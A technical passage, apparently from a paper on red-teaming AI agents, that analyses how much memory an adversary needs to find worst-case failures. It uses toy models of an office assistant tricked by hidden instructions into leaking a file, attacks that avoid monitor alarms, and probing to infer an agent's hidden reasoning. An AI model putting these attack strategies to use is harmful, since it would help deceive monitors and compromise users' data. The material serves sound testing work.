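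With other measures, a cap can make memory necessary even with only one quantity to track. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an investor who maximises expected long-run average profit while keeping that average non-negative in at least 95% of runs. Such problems can require both randomisation and memory. They concern long-run averages, so they are only an analogy for a test in which an alarm ends the run.

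Testers might also measure how often the agent fails among the runs that set off no alarm. This conditional probability seems a poor headline figure, because maximising it can favour bad attacks. The loud message scores 100%, because every run without an alarm is a leak, while the quiet one scores 0.2/0.95, or about 21%. An attack that succeeded once in a hundred tries and set off an alarm in the other 99 would also score 100%.

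Conditional goals can also need memory. In the password example, suppose the goal is to maximise the probability that the first half leaks, given that the second half does. A deterministic memoryless adversary gets either 0 or an undefined ratio (0/0), while one with memory gets 1. The need for memory has been known since Andrés and van Rossum (2008), whose work *noDice* (2026) cites. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) constructs optimal strategies with three memory values: neither event has happened, the goal has happened, or the condition has happened. Once one event has happened, the adversary maximises the chance of the other.

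An older method turns the conditional problem into plain reachability by sending a run back to the start whenever it can no longer meet the condition. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) notes that this gives an answer in polynomial time but fails for conditional averages, such as the mean damage in runs without an alarm. The restarts also create loops that make the model slow to solve. Češka and colleagues avoid the loops by guessing a value λ, checking whether any strategy makes Pr(goal and condition) − λ · Pr(condition) positive, and then narrowing the guess.

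### Putting the missing quantity into the state

In the examples with deadlines, several events or total damage, the adversary needs memory because the state leaves something out. The remedy is to put it in. Let m be the missing quantity, such as turns left, events seen or damage so far. It must have finitely many values, and a fixed rule u must give its next value from its current value and the latest transition. The enlarged model has states (s, m) and the transition probabilities

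P((s′, m′) | (s, m), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if m′ = u(m, s, a, s′), and 0 otherwise.

The new target set contains the pairs in which the adversary has met its goal. For the leaked records, these are the pairs with m = 3, where 3 stands for "three or more".

The history of a run determines m, so an adversary with full memory can do exactly as well in the enlarged model as in the original. The goal in the enlarged model is plain reachability in a finite, fully visible MDP, so the theorem applies again, and some deterministic memoryless strategy on the pairs (s, m) is optimal. In the two-turn example, this strategy sends *b* when two turns are left and *a* when one is left.

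Whether that adversary counts as memoryless depends partly on whether the information it tracks is treated as part of the state or as part of its memory. *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (2025) describes how a memoryless strategy that sees a counter in the model becomes, in the model without the counter, a strategy that keeps the counter in memory. An adversary that takes only the current observation as input can therefore still be optimal if the tester adds the turn number and the running totals to that observation. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) handles turn limits in the same way, by adding a step counter to its bounds on the reachability probability.

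The price is a larger model:

| Goal | What to add to the state | Number of states grows by a factor of at most |
|---|---|---|
| Fail before detection | nothing | 1 |
| Fail within N turns | turns left | N + 1 |
| k events in a fixed order | events completed | k + 1 |
| k events in any order | the set of events seen | 2^k |
| Total damage of at least D, in whole units | damage so far, up to D | D + 1 |
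| At most k alarms | alarms so far, up to k + 1 | k + 2 |
| d separate budgets of at most B each | amount spent from each, up to B + 1 | (B + 2)^d |

The factors multiply. A version of the office assistant with 4 states, a 20-turn limit, three events to trigger in any order and a damage threshold of 10 has at most 4 × 21 × 8 × 11 = 7,392 states, which is still a small model.

Tracking which of twenty events have happened multiplies the number of states by about a million. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, enlarge the model in this way to compare the probabilities of different events, and their running time is exponential only in the number of different target sets. Tracking money can also enlarge the model greatly. A threshold of $1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write down but needs about a million copies of the model if one counts in dollars.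 Haase and Kiefer prove that the problem is EXP-complete when the goal may combine several thresholds with "and", "or" and "not", so every algorithm for that version needs exponential time in the worst case. For a single threshold, Randour and colleagues report the weaker result that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which makes a fast general algorithm unlikely, and the best known algorithm takes exponential time. A tester can often reduce the number of copies by counting in units of $10,000 and accepting the rounding error.

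Hahn and Hartmanns's algorithms save storage by working through the budget one unit at a time and reusing a single copy of the model. They also return the best probability for every smaller budget without extra computation, so a tester can see how quickly the risk rises with the adversary's resources.

This remedy works only if the added quantity stays within a finite range. Damage that only accumulates meets this condition easily, because all totals above the threshold can be treated the same. Quantities that can fall as well as rise, such as an account balance, may have no such range. Randour and colleagues prove that with four such quantities, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a strategy meets a given set of probability requirements. A cap on the probability of detection is a different exception because it applies to all runs together, so no record of a single run can replace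 the adversary's random choices.

### Which of these goals come up in practice

Turn limits are the most common of these goals, because every test run has to stop. With a limit of one turn, as in the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the adversary has nothing to remember. Limits on attempts are also common. Failures in several steps occur whenever an agent has to find data before it can send it out, but the environment often records the earlier steps, as it does with the office assistant's file. Damage thresholds make sense for agents that handle money or records, and detection limits for agents that work under a monitor. An ordinary attack success rate is a poor measure of total damage unless the tester builds a damage threshold into the definition of success.

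An adversary that reads the entire conversation before each message has all it needs for these goals, because it can count the turns, the secrets revealed and the alarms it has seen. The problem arises for adversaries that see less, such as an attack model that receives only the agent's latest reply. If that model has three turns to collect two halves of a password, its input should include the number of turns left and the halves it already has.

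## What changes when the agent has a memory of its own?

So far the office assistant has treated each message as if it were the first. A real assistant remembers earlier messages, which affect how it handles the next one. The theorem still covers such an agent, but only if the state includes the agent's memory. An adversary that observes only the agent's surroundings can be far less effective than one that also remembers earlier interactions.

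### The agent as a machine with memory

Let M be the set of values the agent's memory can take. An *action rule* π(b | s, m, a) gives the probability that the agent does b when the environment is in state s, the memory holds m and the adversary does a. An *update rule* u then gives the next memory value, m′ = u(m, s, a, b).

Suppose the office assistant starts out wary and becomes permanently trusting once it has answered a routine request with the file open. When it is trusting, a hidden instruction makes it try to send the file with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4, and report the sender with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3. The mail filter still stops half of all attempts. When the file is closed, the original table still applies.

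| State and memory | Message | Sent | Blocked | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, wary | routine request | 0 | 0 | Open or Closed (0.5 each), now trusting |
| Open, wary | hidden instruction | 0.2 | 0.3 | Open, still wary (0.5) |
| Open, trusting | routine request | 0 | 0 | Open or Closed (0.5 each), still trusting |
| Open, trusting | hidden instruction | 0.4 | 0.1 | Open, still trusting (0.5) |

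"Open" is no longer enough to predict what happens next. A hidden instruction succeeds with probability 0.2 after some histories and 0.4 after others, so the environment state alone is not Markov. The pair (s, m) is. Its transition probabilities are

P_π((s′, m′) | (s, m), a) = Σ_b π(b | s, m, a) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the agent's actions b for which u(m, s, a, b) = m′. Nothing on the right depends on how the run reached (s, m). This is the product model, and with n environment states it has at most n · |M| states. Its target set contains every pair whose environment state is a failure. If M is finite, the theorem applies, and some deterministic memoryless strategy on the pairs is optimal.

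Against the assistant in the table, that strategy sends routine requests until the assistant is trusting, then sends a hidden instruction whenever the file is open. It succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + … = 0.8. A deterministic adversary that sees only Open or Closed must send the same message every time the file is open. If it always attacks, the assistant never becomes trusting and the adversary succeeds with probability 0.4. If it never attacks while the file is open, it succeeds with probability at most 0.1.

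Randomising makes up for most of this. An adversary that sends a hidden instruction with probability q whenever the file is open, and routine requests otherwise, succeeds with probability (0.8 − 0.6q)/(1 − 0.5q). This probability is 0.67 for q = 1/2 and 0.78 for q = 0.1, and it approaches 0.8 as q approaches 0. A smaller q only makes the attack take longer, because waiting carries no penalty and the assistant eventually becomes trusting anyway.

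The adversary does not have to read m directly if it knows the update rule and sees everything that goes into it. It can then keep its own copy of m and update the copy each turn. This requires at most |M| memory values, and V_hist equals V_full. If the updates are random, or depend on something the adversary cannot see, the copy can differ from m.

### When a wrong message ends the run

Now consider an agent that doesn't let the adversary retry. The adversary can send message A, a forged proof of identity, or message B, a request for a customer's record. The agent hands over the record only if it gets A and then B. After any other order, it closes the conversation and the run ends safely. Until the run ends, the adversary sees the same thing every turn, so there is only one visible state.

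An adversary with one bit of memory sends A, records that it has done so, and then sends B, so it always succeeds. A deterministic memoryless adversary either sends A twice or starts with B, so it never succeeds. A memoryless adversary that sends A with probability p each turn succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

The gap widens with the length of the sequence. Suppose the agent fails only after n alternating messages A, B, A, B, ..., with n even, and any departure ends the run. The memoryless adversary then succeeds with probability (p(1 − p))^(n/2), which is at most 2^−n. This bound is about 0.001 for n = 10 and about one in a million for n = 20. The adversary with one bit of memory still succeeds every time, because it only has to remember which message it sent last. A step counter would work equally well.

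Even the best memoryless adversary can therefore be arbitrarily bad at finding failures. For any ε > 0, there is an agent for which V_hist is 1 and V_mem is below ε. When n = 10, the agent fails every time against an adversary that can alternate, but a tester using the best memoryless adversary would see no failures in 1,000 runs with probability 0.38.

How much an adversary loses by having no memory depends on how much it has to vary its messages. If it has to send ten As in a row, it needs no memory. If it has to send nine As and then a B, a memoryless adversary that sends A with probability 0.9 each time succeeds with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.04.

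The loss also depends on whether mistakes are final. Suppose the agent never closes the conversation and fails as soon as the last ten messages it has received alternate between A and B, ending with B. An adversary that picks each message by coin toss will eventually succeed, after 1,364 turns on average. With finitely many states and messages, choosing uniformly at random has some chance of success whenever any strategy does, because it has some chance of producing the right messages. V_mem is therefore zero only if V_hist is zero, but it can still be too small to be of much use, such as one in a million when a tester can do only a few thousand runs.

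These agents are mathematically similar to the assistant in the previous section that held a password in two halves. In that example, the tester knew what to add to the state because the record of past events was part of the tester's own definition of failure. When the record is inside the agent, a tester who has not looked for it may not know it exists.

### Agents that use only the last few steps

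Many agents respond only to recent events, and an adversary facing one of them needs to remember only recent events too. The idea goes back to William Press and Freeman Dyson's 2012 work on the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. They showed that a player with a longer memory than the opponent's gets the same results as some player with a short memory. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) explains that a pattern longer than the opponent's memory can never influence what the opponent does. Which short-memory player gets the same results depends on the opponent, so nobody can work it out before the game without knowing the opponent.

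Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove a general version. A strategy is *K-memory* if it depends only on the current state and the last K steps, where each step records the state and everyone's actions. If the agent's strategy is K-memory, some deterministic K-memory adversary does at least as well as any other adversary, including those that remember the whole run. When K = 0, both the agent and this adversary are memoryless. An adversary facing several agents with different memory lengths needs a memory as long as the longest of theirs.

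The proof uses an MDP in which each state consists of the current environment state and a sliding window of the last K steps. The agent's action probabilities depend only on the window and the current environment state, so the adversary faces an ordinary MDP and has an optimal deterministic memoryless strategy. A memoryless strategy in this MDP is a K-memory strategy in the original game.

To compare this with unlimited memory, Zhu and Lin average over the older history. Suppose a long-memory adversary acts differently after two histories that share the same last K steps. A K-memory adversary can choose randomly between those actions, weighting each by the probability of its older history given the recent steps. Because the agent's behaviour does not depend on the older history, each combination of recent steps and action occurs equally often under both adversaries, so their payoffs are the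 same. The weights may change from turn to turn, which would also require a step counter, but the MDP on windows has an optimal strategy that needs neither a counter nor randomness.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves the same result for AI agents that play a repeated game with publicly observed actions, and handles unlimited memory more directly. For each window, Kang takes the highest value that a long-memory rival ever gets after a history ending in that window. This value is at most what the best next action would yield if the same values applied from the next turn on. Applying this bound repeatedly shows that the highest value is at most that of the best K-memory strategy.

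Both proofs assume *discounting*, meaning that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Reachability doesn't need this assumption, because there are finitely many windows and so the theorem for finite MDPs applies directly. A tester who trains an adversary on discounted rewards should still be careful, because heavy discounting can change which adversary is best. In the earlier example with messages *a* and *b*, an adversary with unlimited time does best to keep sending *b*, the weaker message that it can repeat. If rewards lose half their value each turn, it does best to send *a* at once, even though this locks it out half the time.

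Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, had already obtained a K-memory result for average payoffs per round, for opponents that give every action some probability in every situation. One of their examples resembles an agent that tolerates a single suspicious message but not two in a row. The opponent cooperates with probability 0.1 if the other player has just defected twice in a row, and with probability 0.9 otherwise. A player earns 3 points if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The best response alternates between cooperating and defecting, and earns 3.65 points per round (the paper prints 2.67, which does not match its own numbers). A memoryless player earns 2.7 by always cooperating, 1.4 by always defecting and about 3.04 with the best random mixture. The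 opponent remembers two rounds but the best response needs to remember only one, so the agent's memory length is only an upper limit on the memory the adversary needs.

A tester can rely on these results only if the adversary sees everything that enters the window, including the agent's actions, and faces a single known agent. Zhu and Lin show that the result can fail when the agent is drawn at random from several types.

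The window also has to be bounded. The assistant that becomes permanently trusting is not K-memory for any K, because a long enough run of hidden instructions can push the routine request that made it trusting out of any window. The product model handles this assistant easily, since the assistant's memory has only two values. The number of possible windows also grows exponentially with K. With two visible states and two messages, there are 4^K windows even without recording the agent's replies, which is 1,024 for K = 5 and over a million for K = 10.

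### Adversaries that tamper with the agent's inputs and actions

Some adversaries do more than send messages. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the adversary can change the state of the environment, the observation and reward that reach the agent, and the action that reaches the environment at each time step. An adversary of a software agent might similarly edit a file, falsify a search result or alter a command on its way to a tool.

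McMahan and colleagues model the adversary's problem as an MDP whose state grows during each time step. It starts as the environment state s, then becomes (s, o) after an observation o, (s, o, a) after the agent chooses an action a, and (s, o, a, r) after a reward r. The next step starts with a new s. If the agent chooses its action from the current observation alone, some deterministic memoryless strategy on these states maximises the adversary's expected discounted reward. The adversary therefore needs to remember only what it has seen during the current step.

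The method was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent had 20 steps to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The adversary could act only in two unguarded regions. Without interference, the agent scored 3 points. It scored −100 when the adversary gave it false information about its position, 0 when the adversary moved it, and −160 when the adversary replaced its actions. The agent lost 20 points each time it entered lava, so the scores of −100 and −160 correspond to five and eight entries.

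For agents that use a finite amount of past information, McMahan and colleagues add the agent's memory value m to every state, which gives a product model. Two details of their update rule matter for testing. The agent stores the observation it received from the adversary, not the true one, so a single false observation can influence its behaviour for as long as the agent remembers it. The agent also stores the action it chose, even if the adversary replaced that action, so its record of its own behaviour can be wrong.

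When the agent has a memory m, the adversary has to carry m forward from step to step or be able to read it. The paper's method still takes time polynomial in the size of the agent written out as a table, with one entry for each possible remembered history, but that table grows exponentially with the length of the memory.

### Recurrent networks and the robot experiments

The LSTMs in the robot games are recurrent neural networks. Their m is the set of numbers they carry from one step to the next, and their trained weights determine both the update rule and the action rule. The theorem applies in principle, but with 128 numbers of 32 bits each, m can take up to 2^4096 values, too many to put in a table. In practice, a tester can give the adversary a recurrent network as well and train it, hoping it learns to track whatever matters about m.

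Gleave and colleagues left the victims' memory out of their MDP, although ten of the eleven victim policies they list were recurrent. The only victim without memory was the runner in the game where the adversary won 86% of the time, so leaving memory out of the MDP is not a problem for that result.

The adversary also could not directly observe its opponent's speed. Each robot received the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, but only the positions of its opponent's joints. An adversary that remembered its opponent's previous positions could have estimated how fast it was moving, even when the opponent had no memory.

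It is unclear whether their adversaries had any memory. The paper's appendix lists the training algorithm's settings, including the learning rate, batch size and 20 million training steps, but not whether the adversary's network was recurrent.

In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, adversaries won 88%, 62% and 45% of games against three recurrent victims. The last two rates were lower than those of ordinary trained opponents. As Gleave and colleagues describe their method, each rate is an estimated lower bound on how often the victim loses to its worst opponent. The low rates therefore do not show that those two victims were robust. The adversary may have lacked memory that it needed, or training may have settled on a poor strategy. The paper does not compare adversaries trained with and without memory against the same victim, which would be needed to find out how much memory matters.

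### What counts as the state of a language-model agent

A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, and the model generates each reply from the text it receives as input. Anything it remembers from earlier must therefore be in that input or somewhere the agent can look it up. For a typical agent, this includes:

- the *transcript*, meaning the developer's instructions and all the messages and replies so far;
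- *hidden reasoning*, which the model writes before it answers or between uses of a tool;
- *saved notes*, which the agent keeps in files or a database and can read in later conversations;
- *tool state*, such as open documents, running programs and the results of earlier commands.

Whether a saved file belongs to the environment or to the agent's memory makes no difference, because the product model includes both.

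If the transcript is the whole state and the adversary can see it, as in *There are Levels to It*, V_mem, V_hist and V_full are equal. For example, a memoryless adversary can beat the agent that fails after A and then B, because it sees A in the transcript and sends B. An attack model that receives only the agent's latest reply can do far worse. If the agent gives the same reply to every message in the ten-message sequence, that attack model succeeds with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

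The agent's input can also be shorter than the transcript. Developers sometimes cut older material to save space, and OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, explains which parts they should leave intact. The adversary doesn't need to remember a message that is no longer in the input, unless the agent has saved a note about it or the message has changed something in the agent's tools. A planted note can affect the agent long after the conversation that produced it, much like the trust that the office assistant never loses.

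### Which parts real products hide

The reasoning of the leading commercial models is the part outsiders are least able to see. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a 2026 guide covering models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer models return no reasoning text unless customers ask for it.

Each block of reasoning comes with an encrypted copy of the full text, which the customer's software sends back unchanged in later turns. Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back into the model's input. A tester's program can therefore store part of the agent's memory without being able to read it.

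Testers may not be able to edit what came before that reasoning, either. According to an Anthropic help page, some accounts get an error if they change the instructions, tools or messages that precede a block of reasoning. Dropping the block avoids the error and removes the hidden memory, but it also changes the agent, so a failure rate measured this way may not apply to the product customers use.

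OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and offers summaries on request. It reports how many reasoning tokens the model produced, so a tester can see how long the model reasoned. According to OpenAI, inputs and outputs in a multi-step conversation carry over from one step to the next, while the reasoning is discarded. When a model calls a tool, however, OpenAI recommends sending back all the reasoning since the user's last message, encrypted if OpenAI's servers do not store the conversation.

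OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out a similar rule for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Earlier reasoning stays in the input while the model is calling tools and is dropped after the model gives a final answer. This is an update rule for m, so how much reasoning the agent still has during an attack depends on where the adversary enters the conversation. If the adversary writes as the user after a final answer, the agent's old reasoning is gone, but if the agent reads text the adversary planted in a web page or email in the middle of a task, it still has its reasoning so far.

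With gpt-oss, whoever runs the model can read the raw reasoning. The table shows roughly what different parties can see:

| Part of the state | Outsider who can only send messages | Tester of a hosted model | Tester who runs an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | own messages and any replies | yes, apart from instructions the provider adds | yes |
| Hidden reasoning | no | a summary at most | yes |
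| Saved notes | only what the agent reveals | yes, if the tester runs the storage | yes, if the tester runs the storage |
| Tool state | only visible effects | yes, if the tester runs the tools | yes, if the tester runs the tools |

The developer of a hosted model can see more than an external tester can, so internal and external tests of the same agent may estimate different worst cases. The developer's adversary could in principle use the full product state, which corresponds to V_full, while an external tester's adversary can reach V_hist at best.

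Language models normally choose their words partly at random, including the words of their reasoning, so the same messages and visible replies can leave the agent with different hidden reasoning. An adversary therefore cannot keep an exact copy of m, even if it records the whole visible conversation and knows the agent perfectly. Its problem becomes a partially observable MDP.

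## What if the adversary cannot see the agent's internal state?

An adversary that cannot read the agent's memory m can still learn something about it from the agent's replies. Each reply makes some values of m more likely and others less, and an adversary that remembers several replies can combine the evidence.

### The adversary's problem

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP with a finite set of signals. When action a leads to state s′, the adversary receives signal o with probability O(o | a, s′) instead of seeing s′. Its strategy can depend on past signals and its past actions. The states here are those of the product model. The adversary knows the starting distribution and all the probabilities, so it knows how the agent works and lacks only the current value of the agent's memory.

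Suppose the office assistant decides in its hidden reasoning, before the adversary's first message, whether the sender is a colleague (bit 0) or a customer (bit 1). Each is equally likely, and the bit then stays fixed. The adversary can send a *probe*, a harmless question that the assistant answers in its tone for either colleagues or customers. The tone matches the bit with probability 0.8, independently for each probe, and the probe has no other effect. The adversary can also *strike* by sending one of two messages. One makes the assistant leak the file if the bit is 0, and the other does if the bit is 1. The wrong message gets the sender blocked. The test consists of three probes followed by one strike.

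| What the adversary uses | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The latest reply | 0.8 |
| All three replies, by majority | 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 |
| The hidden bit | 1 |

So V_mem is 0.8, V_hist is 0.896 and V_full is 1. A tester who uses a memoryless adversary underestimates what an outsider could do, and a developer who lets the adversary read the hidden reasoning overestimates it.

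Remembering one extra reply would not help here. The last two replies agree on the right answer with probability 0.64 and disagree with probability 0.32. When they disagree, the adversary can only guess, and it is right half the time. Its overall probability of success is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, the same as with one reply.

### Beliefs

The adversary's *belief* b is the probability distribution over the hidden states given its history. After action a and signal o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

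b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(o | b, a).

The sum predicts where the state has moved, and the factor O gives more weight to states that make the signal likely. The denominator adds up the numerators over all s′, so the new probabilities total 1.

In the example, the belief is a single number q, the probability that the bit is 1. A reply in the customer tone changes q to 0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)). This multiplies the odds of a 1 by four, and a reply in the colleague tone divides them by four, so only the difference between the number of replies in each tone matters. Three replies that agree give odds of 64 to 1, and a two-to-one split gives 4 to 1. These cases have probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, which again gives 0.52 × 64/65 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.896.

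The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the signal, and the probability of each signal depends only on the current belief and the action. Beliefs are therefore the states of a new MDP, and the adversary can always work out which one it is in. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) describes beliefs as *sufficient statistics* for the previous observations, so nothing else in the history helps the adversary choose an action.

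This saves the theorem in a weaker form. If the test has a turn limit, some deterministic strategy that looks only at the belief and the number of turns left is optimal. Without a limit, the adversary may pass through infinitely many beliefs, but only countably many can arise from a given start, because there are finitely many histories of each length. Ornstein's theorem on countable MDPs then gives strategies that use the belief alone and come as close to V_hist as the adversary likes. (An adversary that cannot see whether the failure has happened loses nothing. It can plan as if the failure had not happened, because otherwise it has already succeeded.)

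Such a strategy is memoryless only in the MDP of beliefs. The belief summarises the history, and the adversary cannot compute it from the latest reply alone, so it has to store the belief, or something equivalent, between turns.

### When the adversary can probe for as long as it likes

An adversary with unlimited probes but still only one strike can keep a score. It adds one for each reply that points to 1, subtracts one for each reply that points to 0, and strikes when the score reaches k or −k. The odds are then 4^k to 1 in favour of the chosen strike, so it succeeds with probability 4^k / (4^k + 1).

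| Score needed to strike | Scores to remember between turns | Probability of failure | Average number of probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.941 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.985 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.999 | 8.3 |

The adversary's success probability approaches 1 as it probes more, but never reaches 1. Every sequence of replies is possible for either value of the bit, so a strike after n probes is wrong with probability at least 1/(4^n + 1), and an adversary that never strikes never succeeds. The model therefore has no optimal strategy despite having only a few states, whereas a finite MDP with a visible state always has one.

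V_hist and V_full are both 1 in this version, so hiding the bit only slows the adversary down. Hidden reasoning protects the agent better when the adversary has few turns than when it can keep asking.

### Randomising instead of remembering

An adversary that remembers everything gains nothing by randomising. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen et al., 2010) proves this for POMDPs with finitely or countably many states and for any goal, including reachability. An adversary that tosses coins to choose its messages could instead toss them all before the run and use the nth result on turn n. Once the list of results is fixed, the strategy is deterministic. The original strategy's success probability is the average over all possible lists, so at least one list does at least as well.

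A memoryless adversary can't use such a list, because it doesn't know which turn it is on. That is why randomising helped the blind adversary in the first example. If the tester shows the adversary the turn number, randomising no longer helps, because each combination of turn number and signal then comes up at most once per run. The success probability is therefore linear in each of the adversary's choice probabilities taken separately, so the adversary can move them one at a time to 0 or 1 without lowering the success probability.

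Without a turn number, an adversary may have to choose randomly among several actions after the same signal. Müller and Montúfar cite earlier bounds on how much randomization a memoryless strategy needs. In the worst case, the amount depends on how many states could have produced the signal.

Randomising also helps an adversary with a little memory. Suppose the adversary has unlimited probes, sees the latest reply and can store one additional bit, but cannot see the turn number. The best deterministic strategy succeeds with probability 6/7 (about 0.857). A randomised strategy can store the previous reply and strike with a tiny probability whenever the new reply matches it. If the hidden bit is 1, two successive replies both point to 1 with probability 0.64 and to 0 with probability 0.04. The right strike is therefore about 16 times as likely as the wrong one, and the success probability approaches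 16/17 (about 0.941) as the strike probability shrinks toward zero.

The same trick works with m memory values. The adversary keeps a score on a scale with m levels. It strikes rarely, and only when a reply would push the score off the end of the scale. Its success probability approaches 4^m / (4^m + 1).

No strategy with m memory values can exceed this number. A standard formula for Markov chains gives the odds of one strike over the other as a ratio of two sums, where each term is a product of m transition probabilities. Flipping the hidden bit changes each of those probabilities by a factor of at most four, which limits how well the strikes can match the bit. Each extra memory value therefore cuts the smallest possible error to about a quarter of its previous value, but no finite number of values brings it to zero.

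### Finding the best memoryless adversary

In a fully visible MDP, a linear program finds the adversary's best strategy. When several states produce the same signal, a memoryless adversary has to use the same action probabilities in all of them. The optimisation is then no longer linear, because it multiplies the probability of being in a state by the probability of choosing an action, and both are unknown.

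Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, prove that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, even for a player that sees nothing and repeats one random mixture of actions. A fast algorithm that always found the best strategy would therefore also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof starts from a classic hard problem, finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two of them. Each node becomes a state, and each state has one action that leads to it from anywhere. The player receives a penalty whenever it chooses the same node twice in a row or moves between neighbouring nodes. The best mixture spreads its choices over a set of nodes with no edges between them, and a larger set gives a lower average penalty, so the lowest achievable penalty determines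 the size of the largest set.

Vlassis and colleagues show hardness for minimising a discounted cost, but the result carries over to maximising the probability of failure. One can convert the first problem into the second by ending the run with a fixed probability on each turn and making the agent more likely to fail at that point when the cost would have been lower.

Finding the best memoryless strategy for an adversary that sees nothing is hard because the adversary can randomise. If it had to repeat a single action forever, the tester could try each action in turn. When the adversary sees a signal, finding even the best deterministic memoryless rule is NP-hard.

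A turn limit doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the adversary in the probing example may strike after any of its three probes, and sees the turn number and the latest reply. It can now do better than 0.8 without storing anything:

- After the first probe, it strikes for 1 if the reply points to 1, and otherwise probes again.
- After the second, it strikes for 0 if the reply points to 0, and otherwise probes again.
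- After the third, it follows the latest reply.

This succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.32 + 0.128 = 0.848. The adversary stores nothing, but it can infer from reaching the second probe that the first reply pointed to 0. Allowing early strikes raises V_mem from 0.8 to 0.848, while V_hist stays at 0.896. With any number of probes, strategies of this kind succeed with probability at most 6/7.

A search that adjusts the rule for one turn at a time can miss the better strategy. If it starts from the plan of probing three times and following the last reply, changing the rule for any single turn leaves the success probability at 0.8 or lowers it. Improving on 0.8 requires changing the rules for the first two turns together.

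van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, present a method of this kind for tests of fixed length. It sweeps forwards and backwards through the turns and improves the rule for one turn at a time. The result never gets worse, but they guarantee only a strategy that no single-turn change can improve. The reason is that a change on one turn alters how likely each hidden state is on later turns, and so alters what the same signal implies there.

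Memoryless strategies can still be good in practice. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite work by Cohen and Parmentier, whose memoryless strategies came within 20% of the best possible value on 60% of a large set of benchmark problems. A tester cannot easily tell in advance whether such strategies will come that close against a particular agent.

Giving the adversary more memory than it needs can make a good strategy easier to find. Lusena, Li and colleagues (1999) point out in *My Brain is Full* that a strategy with a fixed number of memory values is a memoryless strategy in a larger model, where the adversary can also read and write a scratchpad. They ran three search methods on ten small POMDPs, mostly with one to four memory values. The searches were more likely to find a strategy with the best possible value when they had more memory than that strategy needed. A tester who knows that one bit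 is enough may still want to train an adversary with several bits.

### What no algorithm can decide

A tester with a complete model of the agent might want to know whether any adversary can make the agent fail with probability above, say, 0.1. An algorithm can answer this in polynomial time for a fully visible MDP, but the question is *undecidable* for a POMDP without a turn limit, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every such model.

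Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol review the results behind this in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013). The question is undecidable even when the adversary receives no signals and only has to choose a finite sequence of actions. It stays undecidable for finite-memory strategies when the memory size is not fixed in advance.

Even a rough estimate of the worst-case probability cannot always be computed. For any ε below one half, no algorithm can always tell whether the probability is at least 1 − ε or at most ε, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold. No algorithm can always recognise models like the probing example either, in which the adversary can get as close to certain success as it likes.

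With a fixed number of turns, the question becomes decidable, because there are finitely many histories and a computer can compare all deterministic strategies. Finding the best one may still take far too long. Müller and Montúfar cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that this problem is PSPACE-complete. The known algorithms for such problems need exponential time in the worst case. With two possible replies per turn, there are about a million sequences of replies after 20 turns and about 10^15 after 50. Lusena and colleagues add that a fast algorithm with a guaranteed margin of error exists only if P = PSPACE, which most computer scientists doubt.

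Undecidability still limits what a fixed budget can show about longer attacks. Let v_N be the highest failure probability within N turns. A tester can in principle compute v_N for any N, and these values rise towards V_hist as N grows. But no algorithm can compute, for every model, how large N must be for v_N to be within 0.1 of V_hist, because such an algorithm would settle the rough version of the question, which is undecidable. A tester who sees the values level off at 0.05 after 30 turns therefore can't conclude from that alone that an attacker with more turns would do no better.

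| Question about a known agent | No turn limit | Fixed number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent fail at all? | fast | fast |
| Can a memoryless adversary exceed a given failure probability? | decidable, NP-hard | decidable, NP-hard |
| Can an adversary with a finite memory of any size exceed it? | undecidable | decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| Can an adversary with unlimited memory exceed it? | undecidable | decidable, PSPACE-complete |

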